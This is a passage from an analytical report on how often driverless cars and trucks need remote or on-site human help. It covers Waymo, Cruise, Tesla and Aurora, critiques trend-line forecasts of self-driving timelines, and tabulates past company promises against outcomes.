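| First quarter of 2025, launch software only | 95% | about 5,300 | 99.9% |

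Aurora left the first two weeks of the fourth quarter out of one of its figures because of a software fault that it then fixed. The omission is useful for judging the repaired software, but the trucks were carrying customers' freight in those weeks too, and a driverless service would have had to rescue them.

The 95 percent figure, from Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), covers only loads that ran on the software Aurora had chosen for its launch. In the constant-rate model, a robotaxi that needed on-site help as often per mile as these trucks did on their 270-mile journeys would need it on about one 5-mile trip in a thousand. But the trucks spend most of their time on a single highway corridor, and Aurora had approved driverless operation only by day and in clear weather. A robotaxi would probably need help more often per mile on city streets.

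Aurora never expected to reach 100 percent, because a truck with a flat tyre will always need someone to come and change it. The same is true of a robotaxi, so if a forecast counts field retrievals as human help, better driving software alone can't bring the share of trips completed without help to 100 percent.

Aurora began what it calls driverless deliveries on April 27, 2025. A year later, it promised in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that a new fleet would run "without a partner-requested observer", which implies that the existing trucks still had a person on board. If so, those trucks were not yet driverless in the sense used for robotaxis, and someone was already on board when one needed help.

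## Remote help and stranded cars in driverless services

Operators of driverless services publish little about how often remote staff and field crews help their cars. The main evidence comes from Waymo's filings in California, a few figures Cruise gave in 2023, and Tesla's crash reports to federal regulators.

### From question to answer

Suppose a Waymo car reaches roadworks and its software can't tell which lane a set of oddly placed cones closes. The car sends a request, and Waymo's system passes it to an available agent trained for that kind of question, according to Waymo's letter to Markey (2026). The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that she can also rewind the video to see how the scene developed.

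A remote agent's answer can be general or specific. The agent may mark a lane as closed and leave the rest to the software, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car on a narrow, blocked street has to make room for a truck. The software doesn't normally cross private driveways, so the agent suggests how the car could move aside.

While the software waits for an answer, it keeps driving or stays stopped, and continues to check its surroundings. It can reject the answer or delay acting on it. Waymo describes a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The exchange usually takes seconds.

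Waymo also says that its cars send some requests even when they could proceed confidently without help, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A count of requests would therefore greatly overstate how often people help. For example, if rides averaged one request each, arriving at random, and the software resolved nine in ten before an agent answered, only 37 percent of rides would have no requests, but 90 percent would have no answer from a person.

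Other companies use variations on this routine. Motional, which is testing robotaxis in Las Vegas, has its cars stop and send a proposed plan to an agent, who approves it or suggests another. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, agents approve manoeuvres that fall outside the car's usual limits.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla gives its remote staff more power. They can change a car's destination, restart its systems or move it a short way forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they may drive it remotely from a standstill at up to 2 miles per hour, or up to 10 if the software allows it. Tesla told Markey in a letter that this gets a badly placed car moving without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services.

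Connection delay is more dangerous in remote driving than in remote advice, because the software can check an agent's late answer about traffic cones, for example, against what the sensors now detect. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 4.4 feet at 10 miles per hour and less than a foot at 2 miles per hour. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from the Philippines, where about half its agents work. Tesla gave no figure for its delay.

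Waymo has built one tool that resembles Tesla's. It lets a specially trained agent in the United States move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the wheels at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

### A wrong answer beside a school bus

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with the bus's red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. These are the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, and there was no crash.

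The companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice is most credible when sensor data contradict the advice, for example by showing a cyclist in the suggested path. It is much less credible when the software requests help because it can't interpret the sensor data. The agent's location also rules out overseas staffing, one of Markey's main complaints, as an explanation for this error.

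People disagree about what to call this work. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote drivers "in a very real sense", although they are not full teleoperators. Miller (2026) defends the practice in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* as a normal partnership between people and machines. The Austin case partly supports Koopman, because one person's answer decided whether the car moved.

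The software had already stopped correctly, and the car would have obeyed the law if it had waited, so more human help does not always mean safer driving. Waymo's repairs had not ended the problem either. A month earlier, the company had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars after a federal inquiry into school-bus incidents. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB later began looking at another case of a car passing a school bus, on March 25.

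### Why seven companies withheld the rate

Markey asked each of the seven companies for the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's plan. All seven declined to give these figures, which would largely settle how many trips need remote help.

| Company | Response on how often remote staff help |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency "varies" |
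| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, companies measure it differently, and the figure is confidential |
| Motional | No rate, but a breakdown of what the help was for |
| Nuro | Details could harm security or privacy, or reveal proprietary information |
| Tesla | Skipped the question and cited trade secrets in general |
| Waymo | A trade secret that would show rivals its engineering progress |
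| Zoox | No rate and no specific reason |

May Mobility's point about comparability is fair, since one company might log a session whenever a car sends a question and another only when a person replies. But that is a reason to publish the definition along with the number. The commercial argument is harder to assess from outside. A competitor could learn something from a detailed breakdown by city and time of day, but probably much less from a single annual average.

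Waymo also wrote that software improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile, but gave no figures. Motional reported that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent by 2026. These figures don't establish that Motional's cars need less help overall. Total requests per mile would have fallen by nearly nine-tenths if every other kind of request had stayed equally common, but the share would also fall if other requests had multiplied.

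On March 31, 2026, the day he published the findings, Senator Markey asked federal safety regulators to investigate. He also promised a bill with reporting requirements (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

Cruise is the only large American operator to have given a rate for remote sessions, and it did so under pressure. In November 2023, shortly after Cruise stopped driverless operations, the New York Times reported that workers had intervened to help its cars every 2.5 to five miles. The same passage, reproduced in a post on the mailing list Nexa (2023), gives a figure of 1.5 workers per car, which covers the whole operations staff. Cruise's figure for remote assistants alone was one for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

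According to Teslarati, Cruise chief executive Kyle Vogt replied that the newspaper's mileage figure counted sessions started by the cars, many of which ended before a person looked at them. He said the cars were under remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. Cruise later gave a rate of one session every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo.

These figures are reasonably consistent. If each assistant covered 15 to 20 cars and each car needed help 2 to 4 percent of the time, assistants were busy for 30 to 80 percent of their shifts. If the cars averaged 12 miles per hour in city traffic and had one session every 4.5 miles, each session would last about 27 to 54 seconds.

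In the exponential model, a session every four to five miles leaves only about a third of 5-mile trips without one. For 95 percent of 5-mile trips to have had no human help, about 95 percent of sessions would have had to end before a person became involved. The rest would then have had to last 10 to 20 minutes each to fill 2 to 4 percent of the cars' time, which is implausibly long for requests for directions. Even by Cruise's own figures, the company was therefore almost certainly far below 95 percent on the strictest measure in 2023.

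### What 70 agents can handle

Waymo said in February 2026 that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. It did not disclose how often its cars needed help. Commentators took the low staffing as a sign that the cars need little help. Human Progress reproduced a passage from the newsletter *Understanding AI* that called 70 a "surprisingly small number" for such a fleet.

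A week has 10,080 minutes, so 70 agents provide 705,600 minutes of working time. Divided among 400,000 rides, that is about 1.8 agent-minutes per ride. If agents spend a share *u* of their time on sessions and each session lasts *s* minutes, an average ride has 1.76 × *u* / *s* sessions. When sessions arrive at random, the share of rides without any is

*P* = exp(−1.76 × *u* / *s*)

With one-minute sessions, *P* reaches 95 percent only if agents are busy about 3 percent of the time. That would mean that, on average, two of the 70 agents were helping a car at any given moment. Other session lengths give very different results.

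| Length of a session | Agents' busy time if 95% of rides need no help | Rides without help if agents are busy 10% of the time | Rides without help if agents are busy 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5% | 35% | 4% |
| 30 seconds | 1.5% | 70% | 35% |
| 1 minute | 2.9% | 84% | 59% |
| 2 minutes | 5.8% | 92% | 77% |
| 5 minutes | 15% | 97% | 90% |
| 10 minutes | 29% | 98% | 95% |

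The staffing figures are compatible with a share of rides completed without help that is well above or well below 95 percent. If agents only helped passengers, and only on 5 percent of rides, 70 of them would be idle for 97 percent of their shifts. Few companies would pay for that, so many more rides could be getting help. But agents also help cars that have no passenger and check whether cabins are clean or occupied, and senior agents deal with collisions, police officers and tow trucks. If half of all sessions involved empty cars, agents could be busy for about 6 percent of the time even if 95 percent of rides got no help. A company also needs spare staff for sudden surges.

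California's count of stops narrows the range only slightly. At the rate for the third quarter of 2026, about 4 stops per 100 rides, 400,000 rides a week would produce 16,000 stops. If each stop took two minutes of an agent's time, the stops would fill less than 5 percent of the available hours. Agents could spend the rest on short exchanges, other duties or waiting.

The quarterly count of stops may omit many of those short exchanges. In a January 2026 filing, Waymo explained that the state's term "stoppage event" covers stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. If the count uses that definition, the estimate would mean only that at least 96 percent of Waymo's California rides had no stop that long, and the share of rides without any advice could be much lower.

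The number of cars per agent isn't a good measure of how well the software drives, either. Waymo had about 43 cars for each agent on duty, compared with Cruise's 15 to 20, but the two companies may have given their agents different tasks and had different shares of their fleets on the road. Chinese ratios are even harder to compare with Waymo's. According to Miller, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use remote driving, which takes a worker's full attention while it lasts. A company whose staff sometimes drive remotely could need more people than Waymo even if its cars ran into trouble no more often.

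### The power cut of December 20, 2025

During a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark, too many driverless cars requested remote advice at once. Waymo reported in a filing that 829 of its cars were in the area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that the car may go and waits for the answer. This worked without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and agents took longer to reply. Some cars stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

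Relatively few cars can overload such a system. If 200 cars each sent one question a minute and each answer took 30 seconds, answering them would occupy 100 agents, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. Once replies fall behind, waiting cars accumulate and block the traffic that other cars have to get through.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops in the affected area, nearly two for every car that drove there. If the definitions match, that is almost as many stops as its whole Californian fleet averaged in a full day the following summer. The company cautioned that ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour had caused some of the stops, and that only an expert review of each one could show whether the car had needed advice.

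Waymo has since made two changes. An alert now warns staff when the cars' requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so that staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. If a person does the marking, that one decision may help hundreds of trips without appearing in any count of remote sessions, which makes "no human help" harder to define.

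### When someone has to go to the car

In more than 96 percent of the stops during the power cut, the car drove on by itself. People retrieved the remaining cars, fewer than 64, some of which were parked out of the way of traffic. First responders moved two cars by hand.

No operator has published its usual rate of field retrieval, but the power cut allows a rough illustration. If 4 percent of Waymo's 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026 had ended in a retrieval, there would have been about 6,500 retrievals, or one for every 630 rides, and 99.8 percent of rides would have needed none. The true share of stops that end in a retrieval could be higher or lower, since a blackout produces an unusual mix of stops. Retrievals would have to be about 30 times as common as in this illustration to push the completion rate below 95 percent on that measure.

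How much disruption a stranded car causes depends heavily on where it stops. In August 2023, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) complained to federal regulators about Cruise cars that had stopped without apparent cause and stayed disabled in traffic lanes for minutes or hours. The city had processed reports of 431 incidents with driverless Cruise cars, including stops that held up buses and emergency crews and cases of failure to give way. Because the reports came from city workers and the public, they can't be used to calculate an incident rate, but they include problems that disengagement figures miss.

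People who don't work for the operator sometimes move its cars. At the scene of a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A company that counted only its own technicians' visits would miss this case. Remote staff can also make it unnecessary to send a crew. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB found.

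### What a 95.5 percent fulfilment rate measures

California's quarterly data show that Waymo fulfilled 95.9 percent of ride requests in the first quarter of 2025 and 95.0, 95.3 and 95.5 percent in the next three quarters, according to Robotaxi Tracker. These percentages include rides on which a person helped the car, so they do not measure the same thing as the 95 percent in forecasts.

In the last quarter, 95.5 percent of requests led to a completed ride, so at most 95.5 percent led to a ride completed without help. The figure sets no such limit for started trips, which are what most forecasts concern. If every failed request failed before a car arrived, the share of started trips completed without help could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

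A shortage of remote staff can also lower the fulfilment rate instead of the completion rate. Zoox told Markey that it may make fewer robotaxis available when its agents are overloaded. Customers then wait longer or get no ride, while the cars still on the road receive prompt help.

The fulfilment rate is also a poor indicator of bad days. It was higher in the fourth quarter of 2025 than in the third, even though the fourth quarter included the power cut. Waymo received about 42,000 requests a day in California, so 15,000 failed requests on one evening would have lowered the quarterly rate by only about 0.4 percentage points.

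Waymo recorded only 13 passenger complaints per 100,000 trips that quarter. If stops were about as common then as in 2026, there were hundreds of stops for every complaint, so either passengers tolerate most stops or many happen when the car is empty.

### Tesla's miles and its remote crashes

Tesla files no comparable figures on stops or requests, so the public record of its robotaxis consists mostly of mileage announcements and crash reports. In July 2026 the company claimed more than 380,000 "unsupervised" miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that the total had passed one million by September 3.

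To go from there to the ten million "autonomous" miles that Tesla claimed in early December, the fleet would have had to average about 100,000 miles a day, or 77 miles per car for 1,300 cars. Growth alone could explain the jump if most of the cars ran without an employee on board all autumn, but the fleet was still expanding and some cars had drivers.

Total mileage alone does not show how often robotaxis need human help. A claim of 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident leaves out remote assistance. Even if "notable" were clearly defined, the rule of three would show only, with about 95% confidence, that such incidents happen less than once per 127,000 miles.

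Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three collisions from Tesla's crash reports in which a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a car would not move forward and the employee on board asked for support. The operator drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. In May 2026, an operator moving a car that was stuck on a dead-end street in Houston struck a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour. The Houston crash predates the July claim, so Tesla either did not consider it notable or did not count the miles around it as unsupervised.

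Three of the 22 crash reports involve remote interventions, which establishes that Tesla's staff do drive cars remotely and sometimes do it badly. Electrek remarks that every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out the interventions that ended well. Only Tesla knows how many times operators took over in that period. Three low-speed collisions would be alarming out of ten interventions but a good record out of 10,000.

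The overall crash count is nearly as hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) estimated that Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in about 800,000 paid miles up to mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. By Tesla's own estimate, an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. But other drivers caused many of the robotaxi crashes, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that the software was not at fault in most of the 17 crashes that Tesla fully described in May. The driverless total was still only about 380,000 miles in July, so an employee must have been on board for most of the 800,000 miles and may have prevented other crashes.

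The autumn reports cover a larger fleet with fewer people on board. The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports and questioned whether the cars qualify as Level 4. Level 4 allows a remote rescue after the software has brought the car to a safe stop, but the interventions mean that some of Tesla's driverless trips still need a person to drive.

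## Extending the trend lines

Operators don't publish how often remote staff help their cars, so outside forecasters can't extrapolate that rate. Forecasters have instead extrapolated how often drivers behind the wheel take over, using Tesla owners' logs and California's test reports. The dates they predict therefore don't account for remote assistance or for staff going out to retrieve cars.

### From a series of rates to a date

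Going from 100 to 200 miles per disengagement halves the number of takeovers, and so does going from 10,000 to 20,000. Forecasters therefore use the logarithm of the miles, which rises by the same amount with every doubling, and fit a straight line to it:

ln *M* = *a* + *b* × *t*

Here *M* is miles per disengagement, *t* is the date in years, and *a* and *b* are the numbers that bring the line closest to the recorded points. The doubling time is ln 2 / *b*. To get a date, the forecaster chooses a threshold *T* and finds where the line crosses it:

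*t* = (ln *T* − *a*) / *b*

A system that averages 100 miles today and doubles every year would reach 800 miles in three years and 51,200 in nine.

Because the points scatter around the line, both its slope and the projected date are uncertain. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, fitted such lines to monthly totals from the 2017–2019 California data that Hong and colleagues had analysed car by car. Cruise's disengagement rate fell by about 7 percent a month, which doubles miles per disengagement every ten months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly seven to 14 months. Waymo's rate fell by about 2 percent a month, a doubling every 33 months. Its interval runs from a doubling every 13 months to a slow decline in miles per disengagement, in which case Waymo would never reach a higher threshold.

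Waymo's monthly counts also varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements happened independently. Without a correction for this extra variation, Waymo's improvement would have looked almost statistically significant. Pan and colleagues made the correction, and they advise continued monitoring rather than a claim of progress.

### METR's estimate for Tesla

In July 2025, METR estimated how fast Tesla's supervised system was improving, as part of a comparison with AI systems doing software, mathematics and other tasks. METR measured every task by how long a person would take to do it, so it had to convert miles into hours.

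METR took the average distance between disengagements for each software version from the FSD Community Tracker and dropped versions with few city or highway miles. It gave city and highway miles equal weight so that a version would not look better just because it was driven mostly on highways. It then converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and multiplied the average time between disengagements by ln 2 to get the duration of a drive with an even chance of success.

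Suppose a version averages one disengagement per 200 city miles and one per 600 highway miles. If it drove 600 miles of each in 30 hours, it would average four disengagements, or one every 7.5 hours. Multiplying by 0.693 gives 5.2 hours, the driving time it would have a 50% chance of completing without a disengagement, assuming a constant hourly rate.

METR found that the length of drive Tesla's system can complete doubled about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. The length of software and reasoning tasks that AI models can complete doubled every two to six months. The assumed speeds and the factor of ln 2 don't affect Tesla's growth rate, because they scale every version's result equally. In the constant-rate model, the length of drive that the system completes 95 percent of the time also doubles as often as the length it completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons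 of Frontier AI Models*, METR similarly expects language models' trends at high reliability to resemble those at 50 and 80 percent.

METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but said that Waymo does not publish the data needed for the same calculation. Waymo had claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR was unsure how to interpret the claim. METR's estimate therefore covers only Tesla's supervised system in private cars, and it predates version 14 of that software.

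### Roth's projection for 2031

In 2026, Roth fitted a line to the tracker's miles per critical disengagement. He used six points, which rise from 128 miles for version 10.12.2 to 1,950 miles for all of version 14 as of June 2026. Each point has twice the weight of the one before, so the last has just over half the total weight.

The fit has miles per critical disengagement doubling every 0.97 years. Roth's threshold is 48,000 miles, his estimate of Waymo's level when it removed its safety drivers. That is 24.6 times the June 2026 figure of 1,950 miles. The fitted line crosses the threshold around 2031, with a 90 percent interval from 2030 to 2033.

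He also writes that by 2032 the high end of the interval for the mileage itself is about a hundred times the low end. His published code gives only about a 17-fold difference, and his range of 2030 to 2033 matches the code. A hundredfold difference would put the crossing anywhere from about 2029 to 2036.

The sixth point averages all of version 14, including the release that supplies the fifth point, while each of the first five describes a single release. So part of the jump from 1,051 miles at the fifth point to 1,950 at the sixth comes from a change in what Roth was counting. Some of his dates are also wrong. He places version 12.6.4 in mid-2023 and 13.2.9 in mid-2024, but Tesla was still promoting 12.5.2 in September 2024. The table shows how the result changes with each choice.

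| Version of the fit | Doubling time | Crossing of 48,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| As Roth published it | 0.97 years | Late 2030 |
| Both misdated versions moved to January 2025 | 0.89 years | Mid-2030 |
| Equal weight for all six points | 1.18 years | Early 2032 |
| Sixth point left out | 1.21 years | Late 2032 |

These choices move the date by about two years in all. The tracker's volunteers are also an unusual group of drivers, which the interval does not account for.

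### Where the Waymo threshold comes from

Roth starts from "approximately 30,000 city miles between disengagements" and gives no source for the figure. It is close to Waymo's official California figure for 2020, which The Robot Report lists as 29,945 miles per disengagement.

That figure is a doubtful guide to when a company can remove its drivers. Waymo first removed them in Phoenix, Arizona, where its cars drove 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel between 2019 and September 2020, according to VentureBeat. Its California figure for 2019 was only 13,219 miles per disengagement. In San Francisco, Waymo was driving without anyone on board in 2022, after reporting about 7,900 miles per disengagement for 2021. Depending on the city and year, the "Waymo threshold" could be anything from 7,900 to 30,000 miles. California's definition of a disengagement also differs from the tracker's definition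 of a critical disengagement.

To convert city miles to miles on all roads, Roth divided 30,000 by 0.625, approximately the share of the tracker's miles driven in cities. This is correct only if critical disengagements never happen on highways. Comparing city miles directly avoids the problem. Version 14.3 averaged 853 city miles per critical disengagement. Reaching 30,000 would require a 35-fold improvement, which would take about five years at Roth's rate. Reaching 7,900 would require a ninefold improvement and take about three years.

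Tesla already runs robotaxis in several cities with no employee on board. It did not wait for either number, and its owners' average is far below Roth's threshold. A company can choose easier streets for its driverless cars and support them with remote staff, so an average for private cars on all roads does not determine when it removes the driver.

### Two doubling times, several thresholds

Closing a 24.6-fold gap takes about 4.6 doublings. Counting from June 2026, that would take 4.5 years at Roth's rate, until late 2030, or 7.7 years at METR's rate, until early 2034.

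METR used disengagements in general, while Roth counted only those that owners judged critical. Under the constant-rate model, the tracker's shares of clean drives imply that owners took over for any reason about every 26 miles with version 12.3, every 98 with 14.2 and every 40 with 14.3. From 12.3 to 14.3, miles per disengagement of any kind rose by only about half, while miles per critical disengagement rose tenfold. Owners may have logged minor takeovers more fully with 14.3, but the choice of event affects the trend line's slope as well as its starting point.

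The choice of threshold matters even more. The next table uses critical disengagements and starts from 1,950 miles in June 2026. Its last column applies METR's slower rate for comparison, although METR did not estimate that rate for critical disengagements.

| Share of trips without a critical disengagement | Miles needed | Date at Roth's rate | Date at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of 5-mile trips | 97 | Passed by 2022 | Passed by 2022 |
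| 95% of 18-mile drives | 351 | Passed in 2025 | Passed in 2025 |
| 99% of 5-mile trips | about 500 | Passed with version 14 | Passed with version 14 |
| 99.9% of 5-mile trips | about 5,000 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 99.99% of 5-mile trips (Roth's threshold) | about 48,000 | Late 2030 | Early 2034 |
| 99.999% of 5-mile trips | about 500,000 | 2034 | 2039 |

Roth's date of 2031 is therefore a forecast for completing 99.99 percent of short trips without human help. For 95 percent, the same line gives early 2022. The earliest of his six points, at 128 miles, was already above the 97 miles needed for 95 percent.

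Counting every takeover gives a later date. Version 14.2 reached about 97 miles per disengagement, but 14.3 fell to about 40. Returning to 97 would take 15 months at Roth's rate and about two years at METR's, which puts the date in 2027 or 2028. If one bad release or better record-keeping caused the drop, Tesla could be back above 95 percent much sooner.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that self-driving takes so long because it is "a march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine, and each additional nine, starting with 99 percent, takes as much work as the first. Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was very close, but Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the public until October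 2020, according to Understanding AI.

Karpathy's argument is consistent with exponential progress if a company does the same amount of work each year. Each nine cuts failures tenfold, so if each also takes the same amount of work, failures fall by a constant factor each year, which is exponential. A tenfold improvement is 3.3 doublings, so a nine takes 3.2 years at Roth's rate and 5.5 at METR's.

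Karpathy guessed that his team went through two or three nines in about five years. That would mean a doubling every six to nine months, faster than either estimate, but he was unsure of the number and did not say what it measured. The owners' logs show slower progress over a later period. The share of drives with a critical disengagement fell from about 16 percent in 2022 to 1.5 percent in early 2026, a gain of roughly one nine in a little under four years.

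The main disagreement is over how many nines are enough. A 95 percent completion rate is 1.3 nines, while a large driverless fleet may need three or four if each failure means sending a technician. Karpathy's goal is even more distant: self-driving at a scale where people no longer need a driving licence. He said the industry was "not even near done". He also said that remote staff make driverless cars look more independent than they are, though he admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's operation.

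Exponential improvement would stop if each nine took more work than the one before, or if companies put in less effort. Perrone (2025), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, uses a model from reliability engineering in which experience, rather than time, drives improvement. Without its adjustment for the number of deaths per crash, the model is

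failure rate = *α* × *m*^(−*β*)

Here *m* is the total number of miles driven, *α* sets the starting level and *β* measures how quickly engineers learn from those miles. If *β* is 0.5, each nine takes 100 times as many total miles as the one before, and if *β* is 0.3, it takes more than 2,000 times as many. Perrone, who heads a self-driving company, chose these values as illustrations, so they don't measure how fast real fleets learn.

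The model can still produce a straight trend line while a fleet is growing. If total mileage doubles every year and *β* is 0.5, the failure rate halves every two years. Once the fleet stops growing, total mileage rises by a fixed amount each year, and each additional nine takes longer than the last. A forecaster who had seen only the years of growth would expect progress too soon.

### Why trend lines break

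Waymo's official figures provide a test of the method. A trend line fitted to its miles per disengagement for 2017 to 2020 doubles every 1.3 years and fits very well, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would mean that every point lay on the line). Extending the line gives about 46,000 miles for 2021 and 370,000 for 2025, but Waymo reported about 7,900 and 19,234. The 2021 figure fell below even the 90 percent prediction interval, which ran from about 20,000 to 108,000 miles.

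In 2021, Waymo drove more than 2.7 million miles in San Francisco with its new vehicle and fifth-generation system (Waymo, 2022). The earlier data points contained no information about how that vehicle would perform there.

Better statistics would not have solved this. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied eight reliability models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. Most of the models' forecasts were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the researchers corrected the models for their past errors, four of the five they compared in detail roughly agreed on a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. That fits Waymo's official average of 11,017 miles for 2018, since the median is about 0.69 times the average if disengagements occur at a constant rate. But the researchers warned that a model's good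 record doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for the latest software. An update could make the car far worse, and the forecast would not change until the next disengagement.

A trend line can also break because companies count disengagements differently. Brad Ideas' *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* suggests that companies reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were probably trying to count only true safety cases, while companies below that figure may have counted others too. A company could therefore report a sudden improvement by narrowing its definition, without changing its software.

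Forecasters sometimes compare disengagement rates with a threshold for a different event, such as collisions. IDTechEx's *Robotaxis on the Rise* (2025) put the 2023 average for the top three companies testing robotaxis, excluding Cruise, at 86,000 miles per disengagement. It compared this with roughly one collision per 200,000 miles for American drivers and predicted that robotaxis would overtake human performance in 2025. Waymo and Zoox both reported well under 86,000 miles per disengagement for 2025. The evidence that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers came from crash records, not disengagements.

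Once the driver is removed, there are no more takeovers to count, and the car may face problems that the driver used to prevent. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone "a false summit", because people may unconsciously smooth over difficult situations. One example is a light tap on the accelerator, which the tracker doesn't count as a disengagement.

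Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that it favours a company with a long head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still open a faster path. Progress can also be faster than a trend predicts. Version 13.2 averaged 444 miles per critical disengagement. Extending that figure from January 2025 at METR's rate gives about 800 miles by June 2026, but the tracker showed 1,950.

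## Dates promised by companies and what happened

Executives gave dates for self-driving cars years before outsiders had a trend to extrapolate. Their promises nearly always concern whether someone in the car must drive or supervise. The promises rarely cover remote assistance or sending staff to retrieve a car, so a company could keep such a promise even if remote staff helped on every trip.

### Eleven promises and their outcomes

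The table lists prominent claims from seven companies. The scoring in the last column is generous, so a service in part of one city counts as a partial success.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | What existed on that date | When it came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars within five years | September 2017 | Free rides for invited families near Phoenix, with safety drivers | October 2020, in part of Phoenix |
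| Nissan, August 2013 | Several affordable self-driving models | 2020 | A hands-off highway system that drivers had to watch | Not yet |
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence | Autumn 2019 | Rides for a limited group near Phoenix | October 2020, in part of Phoenix |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | December 2017 | Driver assistance that needed constant supervision | Not yet |
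| Ford, August 2016 | Large numbers of Level 4 taxis without steering wheels or pedals | 2021 | A small Miami service with safety drivers | Never |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | September 2021 | Lyft had just sold its self-driving unit | Not yet |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Commercial launch at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Cruise test cars with safety drivers | June 2022, in part of San Francisco |
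| Uber, November 2017 | Purchase of up to 24,000 Volvos for self-driving | 2019–2021 | Uber had sold its self-driving unit to Aurora | Never |
| Waymo, early 2018 | A driverless service open to the public in Phoenix | End of 2018 | Paid rides for a limited group, with safety drivers | October 2020 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | 2022 | A fleet of hundreds | Not yet |
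| Elon Musk, Tesla, January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin with nobody from Tesla in the car | June 2025 | Paid rides with an employee in the passenger seat | January 2026, for a few cars |

Some of these claims failed because the technology was late. Ford had planned to build its taxis around software from Argo AI, a company it funded. Argo closed in October 2022, and Ford said profitable self-driving at scale was still a long way off. Musk's December 2015 claim failed for the same reason, since Tesla's private cars still need a supervising driver.

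Waymo's order for Jaguars failed for a different reason. Its software was carrying the public around Phoenix without a driver by 2020, but the company added cars and cities slowly. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In November it provided roughly half a million trips a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is 7 percent of what it said the Jaguars could provide. In May 2018, Waymo had also announced an order for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Both orders were worded "up to", so they set a maximum without committing Waymo to reach it, though many readers took them as forecasts.

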